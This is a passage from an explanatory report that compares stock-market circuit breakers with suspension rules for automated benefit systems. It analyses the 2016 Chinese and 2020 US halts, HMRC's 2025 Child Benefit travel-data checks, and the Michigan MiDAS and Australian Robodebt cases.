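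In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. They compared the ten trading days before the rule with the four days under it, leaving out everything after each day's first halt. They counted price jumps, meaning sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain.

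| | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of trading examined | 2,700 | 624 |
| Minutes with a jump | 13 (0.48%) | 10 (1.60%) |
| Average size of a jump | 0.08% | 0.21% |

The chance of a jump in the next minute also rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point that the index moved towards the threshold. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, and the chance that the price would fall in the next minute stayed around 50% even when the threshold was very near. If there was a magnet effect, it took the form of occasional sudden drops rather than a steadily faster decline.

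A large fall might cause jumps with or without a threshold. To check this, Jian and colleagues examined a week in June 2015, before the rule existed, when the index fell more than 5% on two days. They calculated the distance to an imaginary threshold and found no statistically significant link with jumps.

This comparison is the best part of the study, but it uses very little data. The main calculation uses 15 explanatory variables to explain ten jumps. For one of the three futures contracts, the estimated link was stronger in the June week than under the actual rule, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened in January without the halts. A Chinese national research fund supported the work, and one team member belongs to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute.

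Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge the halts a failure in a more recent study of the same two days, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They add an analysis of the effects that passed between China's A-share and B-share markets. Both studies draw on only two days of halts.

### Four halts in March 2020

The American thresholds of 2012 first came into play when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States.

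| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

At the SEC's request, the exchanges reviewed their own rule and judged it a success. The Working Group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, with advisers from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms. It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other days of that turbulent spring. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, the auctions attracted normal volumes, and prices became steadier afterwards. The group concluded that volatility after the halts was close to January's level, but its detailed results show this only for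 exchange-traded products such as index funds. Volatility in other shares settled at the higher level of the turbulent spring.

The Working Group also found no magnet effect. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. This is weak evidence, because a threshold could speed up a fall even if the index doesn't reach it.

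The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and had done no apparent harm, but it found the evidence of a calming effect "not conclusive". Three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of the trading day, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with what followed. American share prices are also usually most volatile just after the opening and calm down during the morning even without a halt.

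The World Federation of Exchanges, the global industry group for exchanges, published a study by its own researchers in May 2022. According to *Circuit breakers and market quality*, returns stabilised after the halts, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased. Traders also tended to hold back just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect, in which they rush to trade before the market stops. The researchers compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with similar ones just outside it and found no significant difference. Because trading stopped for both groups, that comparison can test whether belonging to the index matters, but not whether halts work.

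*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Its abstract names no funder. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group affected by an event. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. Its authors think the halts helped on balance.

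Chen is more doubtful. He told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. On that view, all four halts were false trips, because prices were responding properly to very bad news.

Trips can also cluster. Between 1962 and the Working Group's report in 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% within a day 16 times, or about once every four years, but four of those falls came within ten days. An agency that expects one false trip in six years is assuming that errors in its weekly audits are unrelated. But a group of badly trained new auditors could cause several false trips in a few months.

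### Pauses in single stocks

After the 2010 crash, exchanges also began to pause trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that large stocks paused too often, some pauses followed erroneous trades, and the reopening auctions worked badly. From 2013, exchanges replaced the rule with limit up-limit down, which sets a band of permitted prices around each stock's recent price. An erroneous order far outside the band cannot go through, so it cannot cause a pause. An agency can similarly check that an audit result is not a typing mistake before counting it towards a trip.

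*Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) examines the original rule. Trading volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices surged around the pauses, then gradually returned to normal. The study also found effects on related stocks that were still trading. Pausing one part of a system can therefore put pressure on the rest. For example, an agency that suspended its model for one type of claim and moved investigators from other types to cover the work would strain its handling of those other types.

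Pauses in individual stocks can also distort an index meant to track the whole market. On 24 August 2015, prices plunged at the opening, and hundreds of stocks and funds paused. An index that takes prices only from each stock's home exchange uses an old price for any stock that has not opened there. The company that calculates the S&P 500 later switched to prices from all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange believes this probably helped the index reflect the market accurately in March 2020.

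A benefits agency could have the same problem. Suppose it suspends its model for an unfamiliar group of claimants because 20% of the decisions about them are wrong. The model's overall error rate will return to 5% because those decisions no longer count. A reset rule based on the overall rate would then allow a restart even though nobody had fixed anything. The agency should test the model separately on the suspended group.

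How trading restarts also matters. In March 2020, some exchanges extended the reopening auction for a fund if its price would otherwise have landed outside set limits. Funds with this protection were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds without it. Nasdaq did not use this protection at the time but has since adopted it.

### Why the studies disagree

The main reason is that nobody knows what the market would have done without the halt. All American stocks stop at once, leaving none to compare against. Researchers have to compare a halt day with other days, and no ordinary day resembles 16 March 2020. Halts also happen at the worst moments, after which some recovery is likely anyway. For the same reason, it was unclear whether alerts caused the fall in deaths at the English hospitals that received them.

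The studies also measure different things. The Working Group asked where the index stopped falling, the federation's researchers looked at how aggressively people traded, and Jian and colleagues counted sudden jumps. A market could have more jumps even while most traders were holding back. The results also depend on the period measured, since volatility may rise in the first minutes after a reopening and be lower an hour later.

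The two most favourable assessments of March 2020 come from the exchanges and their industry group, which have an interest in showing that their rules work. That is a reason to give more weight to the SEC, which examined the exchanges' evidence and accepted only part of it, though the exchanges' and industry group's data may still be correct.

Two studies try to make up for the lack of a comparison with what would have happened without a halt. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) compares longer and shorter pauses in single stocks. The comparison is fair because the auctions after a pause varied in length for reasons unrelated to the stock, but it doesn't show how pausing compares with not pausing. Winkelmann (2025) estimates, from observable risk factors, what the price of S&P 500 futures should have been after major news. Prices took longer to reach a new level when the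 news set off a breaker, and they systematically overshot. Winkelmann concludes that regulators must weigh the appeal of simple, transparent rules against these effects. The findings depend on how well the model estimates the right price.

A benefits agency can do much better than either. The weekly samples that the invented service takes during a suspension will soon show whether the model would have kept making too many mistakes. The agency should keep these results even after an obvious false trip, because they show whether the threshold is set correctly.

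### Where the comparison with public services holds

Exchanges get their signal much faster than agencies do. The index is available every second and its value is undisputed, while the invented service needs 1.7 weeks on average to detect a doubling of errors. But the index only measures falling prices, which may be the correct response to bad news. A distribution shift detector has a similar limitation, because the change it detects may not be a fault. Chen recommends that regulators look for more direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly. An audit gives an agency this kind of evidence about its AI system.

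A 15-minute halt also does much less harm than suspending a public service. Investors keep their shares, and their orders can wait for the auction. The invented service's reset rule requires two clean weekly samples, so even a false trip would last at least two weeks. Staff would find only some of the 600 or so bad claims that the model normally catches in that time. The finding that four short halts did no apparent harm is therefore no reason for an agency to worry less about false trips.

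Exchanges do, however, require stronger evidence for a longer stop, and an agency could do the same. Suppose the invented service held new flags for one week when its CUSUM total reached 5, and suspended the model fully at 7. On average, the hold would begin 1.2 weeks after errors doubled, and a mistaken hold would happen about once in ten months. During the hold, caseworkers would check another 200 of the model's scores. Those checks would raise the total by about four on average, well past 7, if errors had doubled, and lower it by about three if the model was working normally. A mistaken hold would delay about 500 flags by a week. The two thresholds should not be so close that a little bad luck takes the total from the first to the second, as happened in the markets of 1997 and 2016.

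The magnet effect is unlikely to appear in a benefits agency. Traders rush to sell before a halt stops them, but claimants don't know a model's error rate and would gain nothing by applying faster when it is high. The agency's own staff, however, can react to an audit threshold. An auditor who knows that one more error will stop the system may pass a doubtful decision, which keeps the total below the threshold and makes missed trips more likely. Auditors should therefore not see the running total. The inquiries into Michigan's unemployment system and Robodebt, discussed later, show how officials handled warnings they could see.

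A threshold based on complaints is easier for outsiders to exploit. The invented service has about 4,000 flagged cases open at any time, so a contact rate of 5% means only 200 calls. An organised group of fraudsters could make 200 calls to trigger the suspension of the model that looks for them. The agency can reduce the risk by counting each case once and checking a sample of the complaints before suspending the model.

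Chen and colleagues' warning about old records also applies here. If a trip condition only sends alerts at first, as Slack's breakers did, staff may record errors and complaints differently once those records can trigger a stop. The agency should compare the figures from before and after the rule takes effect, and have a second team re-check some of the audits.

The comparison between trading halts and AI suspensions fails most clearly at the restart. After a 15-minute halt, buyers and sellers agree on a new price in an auction, and nobody has to find or repair a fault. A broken data feed will still be broken when the time is up, so an agency cannot let a timer restart its system.

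Rehearsals may be the most useful practice to copy from the exchanges. The companies that distribute market data test the halts four times a year, and major trading firms must take part at least once a year and report any message they could not process. Even so, during the first halts in March 2020, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Options markets had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. In a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a separate computer that keeps printing debt letters for days after the model has stopped. A yearly rehearsal would reveal the fault before anyone received a letter.

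MIAX's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026), a rule change at one US exchange operator, sorts trading halts into regulatory and operational ones. An agency should also record whether it suspended a system because of evidence of harm or a technical failure. A system suspended because its audit results did not arrive can restart once they do, but one suspended for making too many wrong decisions needs repair first.

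## Complaints and calls: the British child benefit checks of 2025

An agency has to pay for audits, but people who lose money through a wrong decision often call without being asked. Thousands of British parents did so in autumn 2025, and the records of their calls can be used to test a trip condition on a real case.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must usually live in the United Kingdom. Between August and October 2025, HMRC used the Home Office's records of air travel to look for claimants who seemed to have left the country. It stopped payments to 23,794 of them while it asked for proof of residence. As of April 2026, HMRC had found 59% of these claimants eligible and 38% ineligible, and had not yet decided the rest, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation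 by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

HMRC says that staff, not software, took every decision to open an enquiry, stop a payment or end a claim. The software only matched two sets of records. But the match determined whose cases staff saw, and HMRC had removed the main check that could have taken an eligible person off the list. A trip condition here would have suspended the whole process, so staff would have opened no new enquiries and stopped no more payments.

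### What changed after the pilot

HMRC tested the idea between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It had warned HMRC that travel data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a real one, and the pilot's data did not cover people who flew out and came home by ferry or train. Experienced staff therefore looked for each person in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records tax on wages, and dropped 527 cases in which the claimant still had a job in Britain. Other checks, such as whether the claimant had died or no longer received Child Benefit, removed 79 more. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

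HMRC counted this as a success because its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in only 50% of cases. Even so, the pilot stopped the payments of about 1,400 eligible people, 39% of those it investigated. This figure took a long time to settle. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises a letter in which HMRC still put the pilot's ineligible share at nearly three-quarters in November 2025. The Detail, an investigative news site in Belfast, reports in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* that claimants successfully appealed about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, which would explain most of the difference. An agency that takes its normal error rate from a pilot should therefore wait until the appeals have been decided.

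Three things changed before the rollout. First, HMRC moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. When HMRC later ran a simplified check on the open cases, it cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of everyone whose payments it had stopped.

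The second change was to the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It grew from six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. HMRC had not tested it and cannot say how many people received it, but believes they were the majority.

The third change was an accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout used data going back five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because about the same share of claims matched as before. An alarm on the share of cases flagged, which would have worked for the sepsis model in Michigan, would not have gone off here. A check on the dates of the flagged trips would have found the fault on the first day. According to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*, one family received a letter on 15 October 2025 about a trip to Portugal that they had booked for October 2023 and never taken. The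 pilot's 12-month limit would have excluded that trip.

The pilot could also have exposed a problem in Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross a land border without passport checks. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee, reports that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there, or 90%, were eligible. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, quotes a senior official as explaining that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases would have been enough if HMRC had counted them separately. In the pilot as a whole, 46% of the people investigated were eligible or had a job in Britain. That rate would give about 64 of the 140 cases, while the rate later seen in Northern Ireland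 would give 126.

### A trip condition based on calls

During the rollout, HMRC tracked the number of calls from claimants but had no target for their experience of the process. The National Audit Office later divided each week's calls by the number of active enquiries to get the contact rate. The last column below is a further calculation that leaves out enquiries HMRC opened in the same week, since most of those claimants would not yet have received a letter.

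| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per active enquiry | Calls per active enquiry opened in earlier weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8% | 15% |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2% | 13% |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6% | 8% |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8% | 6% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0% | 9% |
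| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3% | 8% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7% | 15% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0% | 22% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9% | 18% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8% | 18% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9% | 17% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0% | 17% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 18.7% | 19% |

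HMRC could have decided before the launch to stop opening enquiries if a week's calls reached 12% of active enquiries, provided that at least 1,000 were active. Neither HMRC nor the auditors used such a rule, and this one was devised in hindsight, when it is easy to pick a good threshold.

The rule would have tripped on the figures for the week of 29 September. If managers had seen those figures on Monday 6 October and acted that day, HMRC would not have opened the roughly 14,600 enquiries that followed. It stopped payments immediately in all but about 370 of them. If 59% of the claimants were eligible, as in the rollout as a whole, about 8,400 eligible families would have kept their payments. Another 8,668 enquiries were already active, and those families would have benefited only if the suspension had included restarting their payments.

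HMRC had expected calls to rise as it opened more enquiries, so the number of calls alone would have been hard to interpret. Between mid-August and late September, weekly calls averaged 6.7% of active enquiries. At that rate, the enquiries active in the week of 29 September would have produced about 580 calls, but HMRC handled almost twice as many.

In *Child Benefit*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) says that HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October and that ministers heard of it later that month. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped only at the end of the month. Stopping on 20 October would have prevented about 6,000 enquiries, even without an earlier warning.

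Tomlinson confirmed in a later answer that HMRC's teams were already sharing figures and feedback every week. When asked whether that feedback had mentioned wrongful payment suspensions, Tomlinson replied that HMRC does not routinely publish such information. An internal audit found that no single senior official had been responsible for the exercise. Without such an official, a weekly figure can pass through several teams without anyone stopping the process. Officials can also know about complaints and carry on, as they did with Robodebt (see the next section).

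### How much depends on the threshold

Other thresholds would have produced very different results, again with a minimum of 1,000 active enquiries.

| Threshold | Week of the trip | Enquiries opened after that week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 9% | 18 August | 22,900 |
| 10% to 13% | 29 September | 14,600 |
| 14% to 16% | 27 October | None |

Raising the threshold from 13% to 14% would have made it useless, because it would then have tripped in the week when HMRC was stopping anyway.

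Small changes to the rest of the rule matter just as much. If the rule had required 10,000 active enquiries, the 12% threshold would have tripped two weeks later. A cautious official might also have required two weeks in a row above 12%, to avoid reacting to a single bad week. Because the rate dipped to 11.9% in the week of 6 October, that version would not have tripped until the figures for the week of 20 October came in, when only 743 enquiries were still to come. Requiring the second week would have let through almost 14,000 enquiries.

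A trip in August would probably not have been a false alarm. The employment check was missing from the first day, so the early enquiries may well have gone to eligible people at about the same rate as the later ones. But the evidence was still thin. In the week of 11 August, HMRC handled 85 calls about 871 enquiries. Chance alone could put the call rate for such a week between about 8% and 12%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same parent may call more than once. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of cases.

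HMRC also had no normal period to compare with, because the fault began with the rollout. It could have measured the normal contact rate during the pilot, when it also stopped payments immediately. The comparison would still have been imperfect, since some people call about a 14-page letter only because they cannot understand it. A higher rate could therefore mean more wrongful payment suspensions, a worse letter, or both.

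Reply deadlines may also explain some of the calls from mid-October onwards, but they cannot explain the jump in the week of 29 September. Claimants had a month to send their evidence, and some probably called as the month ran out. The enquiries reaching their deadline in the week of the jump dated from around the beginning of September, when HMRC was opening fewer than 250 a week. So few enquiries could hardly have produced 1,131 calls. The much larger September batches began reaching their deadlines in mid-October.

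Growth in the caseload distorted the rate more seriously. In the week of 15 September, almost half of the active enquiries were less than a week old. The denominator included those claimants before they had anything to call about, so the rate looked low just as HMRC was expanding the checks. A 12% threshold that excluded these enquiries and required at least 1,000 older ones would have tripped in the week of 22 September, before HMRC opened about 18,200 more enquiries.

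The ordinary contact rate also overstates how much things got worse. It rose from 13% to almost 19% between mid-October and early November, mostly because HMRC stopped adding new cases to the denominator. Among older enquiries, shown in the last column of the table, the rate stayed between 17% and 19%. An agency can avoid both distortions by following each week's batch of cases separately and counting how many people call within three weeks of the letter.

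An audit would have been faster than any of these rules. HMRC did not have enough experienced staff to check every case, but two or three people could have looked up a random sample of 200 of August's enquiries in the PAYE system. At the 22% rate found later, they would have identified about 44 people with jobs in Britain, whereas the pilot's process should have left hardly any.

### Why total complaints did not rise

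While calls about the travel checks were multiplying, HMRC saw no increase in complaints about Child Benefit as a whole. Afterwards, it still cited the low level of complaints as a sign of how claimants had fared.

Part of the explanation is that the 23,794 claimants made up only about a third of one percent of the families who receive Child Benefit. In the week of 27 October, HMRC handled 3,205 calls about the travel checks, which was 16% of active enquiries but equal to less than 0.05% of all Child Benefit families. A trip condition based on the share of all families would have needed a threshold so low that an ordinary change in payment dates could set it off. The measure therefore must be limited to the people the particular process affects.

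Calls and formal complaints also measure different things. A parent whose money has stopped calls to get it back. A formal complaint is a separate task, and there is less reason to make one once payments resume. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, out of some 14,000 who had been eligible for child benefit all along. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC regards complaints as one of the main factors associated with compensation, so the low figure largely reflects how few people complained and is a poor measure of how many had lost out.

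### Why the first outcomes were misleading

Once HMRC began to close enquiries, it could count how many people had been eligible. Marks gives the running totals.

| Month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
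| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

In December, 92% of the closed cases were eligible, which made the checks look almost worthless, but the final figure was 61%. Eligible cases closed first because HMRC had made them quick to close. The restored employment check had released 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November, and other claimants could confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain. Ineligible cases took longer because HMRC often had to wait for a reply that never came, and it had just extended the deadline for replies by four weeks.

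A trip condition based on the results of closed cases would therefore have exaggerated the fault. A sounder measure is the minimum error rate, which is the number of people known to be eligible divided by the number whose payments had stopped. The outcomes of open cases cannot lower it. In November it was 45% (10,800 out of 23,800), already higher than the pilot's final 39%. But at the end of October, when the decision to stop was urgent, it was only 11%.

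The figures HMRC gave Parliament at the time rose and then fell. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported in November that HMRC had restored more than 3,600 payments, about 15% of the total, which made the fault look small. In January, according to Dunton, HMRC put the number at 17,048, or 71%. By March it had lowered its figure for the eligible share to about 60%.

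The order in which cases closed cannot explain that reduction, because the 71% was a share of all the cases, and such a share normally grows as more cases close. HMRC had made a recording error. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that the earlier totals included cases HMRC had assessed but never opened. The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry page, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), still says that HMRC had restored over 70% of payments, although UK Parliament gives the inquiry's opening date as 24 April, six weeks after the correction.

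Even the final 61% is uncertain. The National Audit Office thinks telephone confirmation probably lowered the standard of proof, so some people counted as eligible may not have been. A summary on its website gives a narrower count of "over 8000" eligible claimants. This apparently leaves out the 5,327 whom the employment check cleared, though HMRC had stopped their payments too.

### Restarting at 50 cases a week

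HMRC resumed opening enquiries in March 2026, with a limit of 50 a week. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff called and texted claimants to offer help and find out whether they understood the letters. HMRC had put the employment check back at the start of the process. The Home Office had added sea and rail crossings to its data, and HMRC left out anyone from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Most importantly, claimants now had at least a month to send evidence before HMRC stopped any payments.

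This last change means that HMRC cannot reuse a contact-rate threshold from 2025. People who are still being paid have less reason to call, so a rate of 6% might now be as worrying as 12% was then. After a month of opening 50 enquiries a week, HMRC would also have only about 200 active, and 12% of those would be 24 calls. With so few cases, it makes more sense for staff to call the claimants, which also reaches people who would never have called HMRC.

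The cap rose to 100 a week in the second half of April. Marks reports that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and returned the checks to normal operation. At 100 a week it would have opened only about 1,800, so it must have worked well above that rate.

About 650 of the new enquiries, fewer than one in six, had closed, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. Marks reasonably treats this as a sign that the checks still find many ineligible claims. But it is too early to compare this share with the first rollout's final figure of 39%. At a similar stage of that rollout, only 19% of the claimants in closed cases were ineligible. HMRC had therefore expanded the checks before most of the results were in. Its new quality checks could show whether staff were following the process correctly, but not how many of the people selected were eligible.

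HMRC also proposes to extend the period in which it looks for absences. The period was extended by accident in 2025, but this time HMRC plans safeguards, including one against opening enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began. A change this large affects who receives letters, so it would be sensible to bring back the cap of 50 a week until the first results arrive.

### What calls do not reveal

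Some eligible people never call. HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply, and in January it told MPs that about 5,600 open cases involved people who had not responded to letters, calls or other contact. HMRC believed these people had left the country, and many probably had. But an eligible parent may also stay silent because the letter went to an old address, or because a demand for bank statements and medical records was overwhelming. One adviser told The Detail that HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. An eligible family that stays silent distorts both the contact rate, which it lowers, and the number of people found ineligible, which it raises.

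Some groups are also less likely than others to call when a system wrongly selects them. Suppose that 60% of the people a system selects are eligible, and that one in five of those eligible people calls in a given week. The contact rate is then 12% of everyone selected. If the same system selects people who are half as likely to call, perhaps because they speak little English or distrust the office, the rate is 6% and does not reach a 12% threshold, even though the system is wrong just as often. HMRC's equality assessment noted that women, minority ethnic groups and people from abroad are over-represented among Child Benefit claimants. An agency can test for this problem by calling a random sample of selected people who have not been in touch. If many of them are eligible, it should lower the threshold.

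A national rate can also hide a local fault. The 826 claimants in Northern Ireland made up 3.5% of the rollout, so even if all of them had called in the same week, they would have added only a few percentage points to the national rate. A separate rate for Northern Ireland would have been much more sensitive, but it could never have tripped the rule, which required at least 1,000 active enquiries. For small groups, a lower minimum and a higher threshold would work better.

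When telephone lines are full, the contact rate can fall even as the problem grows. The National Audit Office's figures count the calls that HMRC handled, not the calls that people attempted. If the helpline could have answered no more than 1,000 calls a week, the contact rate would have been 11.5% in the week of 29 September, just short of the threshold. It would then have fallen to 8% the following week and below 5% by the week of 20 October, while the number of families without their money more than doubled. There is no sign that this happened. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) reports that HMRC met its telephone targets in 2025–26 for the first time since 2017–18, but that describes all its lines over a whole year. An agency should count attempted calls, including those that get an engaged tone or end while the caller is on hold.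 It should also expect handled calls to rise when it adds staff, as HMRC did that autumn by setting up a dedicated team.

Publicity also produces calls. Press reports began in mid-October, so they cannot have caused the jump two weeks earlier. Later calls are harder to interpret, because HMRC itself asked for them. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* quotes a spokesman telling anyone affected to call the number on their letter. Advice groups were also encouraging people to contact the groups' own helplines, and HMRC's figures would not have included those calls. Among enquiries more than a week old, though, the contact rate hardly changed between early October and early November. Either the publicity made little difference to how many people called, or HMRC was already answering as many calls as it could.

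A surge in calls after press coverage may still point to a real fault. A parent who assumed the letter must be right may call after reading that thousands of others received the same one. To find out whether there is a fault, the agency can draw 100 callers' cases at random and check them against the employment records, which takes a day or two. If the check clears about 13%, as in the pilot, the publicity may account for the surge. If it clears 22%, as in the first rollout, something has gone wrong with the selection.

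The same check, together with counting each case only once, protects against the organised campaigns mentioned in the previous section. HMRC's figures count calls rather than cases, so with 1,000 active enquiries, 30 people calling four times each could have tripped the 12% rule. Asking for the reference number on the letter also excludes callers who have no case. These precautions should not shut out MPs and advisers who call on a claimant's behalf. The agency may hear about some of the silent families only through them, so each family they represent should count as one contact.

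## Benefit systems that ran on despite reversals: Michigan and Robodebt

HMRC stopped its travel checks about a month after parents' calls surged. Officials in Michigan and Australia took far longer to stop two earlier benefit systems, even though judges were already overturning the results. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide fraud cases without staff. Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 and abandoned its central method in November 2019. Robodebt applied a fixed rule to matched records, and the known faults in MiDAS, such as averaged wages and unread documents, were also those of a rule-based program. Neither case is therefore evidence of how learned models fail.

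### How averaging created debts

Both agencies took a person's earnings over a long period and treated them as if they had come in evenly. In Australia, entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure:

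1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights of that year.
3. Compare the average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the average is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show this, demand repayment.

Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefit. That income would have reduced the benefit to $50, so the program calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in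 total, though the person owes nothing.

The calculation is right for people whose pay hardly varies, but many people on benefits have irregular pay. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. This history comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Step 5 also made it expensive not to respond, and in a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them.

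Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged claimants' wages over a 13-week quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the claim. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% of one group of reversed fraud findings to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

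MiDAS also lacked information that claimants had already supplied. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that the agency lost or corrupted records when moving them from a 30-year-old mainframe. Documents that people faxed or posted went into a separate scanning system that MiDAS could not read. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a trade union account, says the program sent messages to obscure online sites, often with delays of six months or more. Claimants who missed a message could not supply facts that might have cleared them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that state auditors later concluded the agency needed to explain its fraud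 accusations better.

### What Michigan's error rates measure

The published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93% because they cover different cases.

| Date of the figure | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | A first batch of more than 20,000 that the computer decided alone | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 that the computer decided alone | 85% |
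| August 2017 | 22,589 that the computer began and an investigator took over | 44% |

According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the 93% came from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud. The computer had decided the reviewed cases (Associated Press, 2017). The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations among them, which at a 93% error rate implies roughly 22,000 cases. If the 40,195 cases in the August figure include these, about three quarters of the remaining 18,000 or so were wrong. This is an estimate, because the agency's totals grew between its announcements without explanation.

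The August figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together they give about 44,100 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%. Some accounts, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, apply the 93% to the whole system and so overstate an already high error rate.

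A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. Fraud requires both an overpayment and an intention to deceive, and the agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. That may be true of the computer-only cases, for which it gave no breakdown of reasons, but it is harder to accept for the cases with staff involvement. Although only 5% of those reversals rested on a finding of no overpayment, 72% involved averaging, and in these the averaged wages were themselves the evidence that the person had worked while claiming. The agency reversed such cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so many of these people may have owed nothing.

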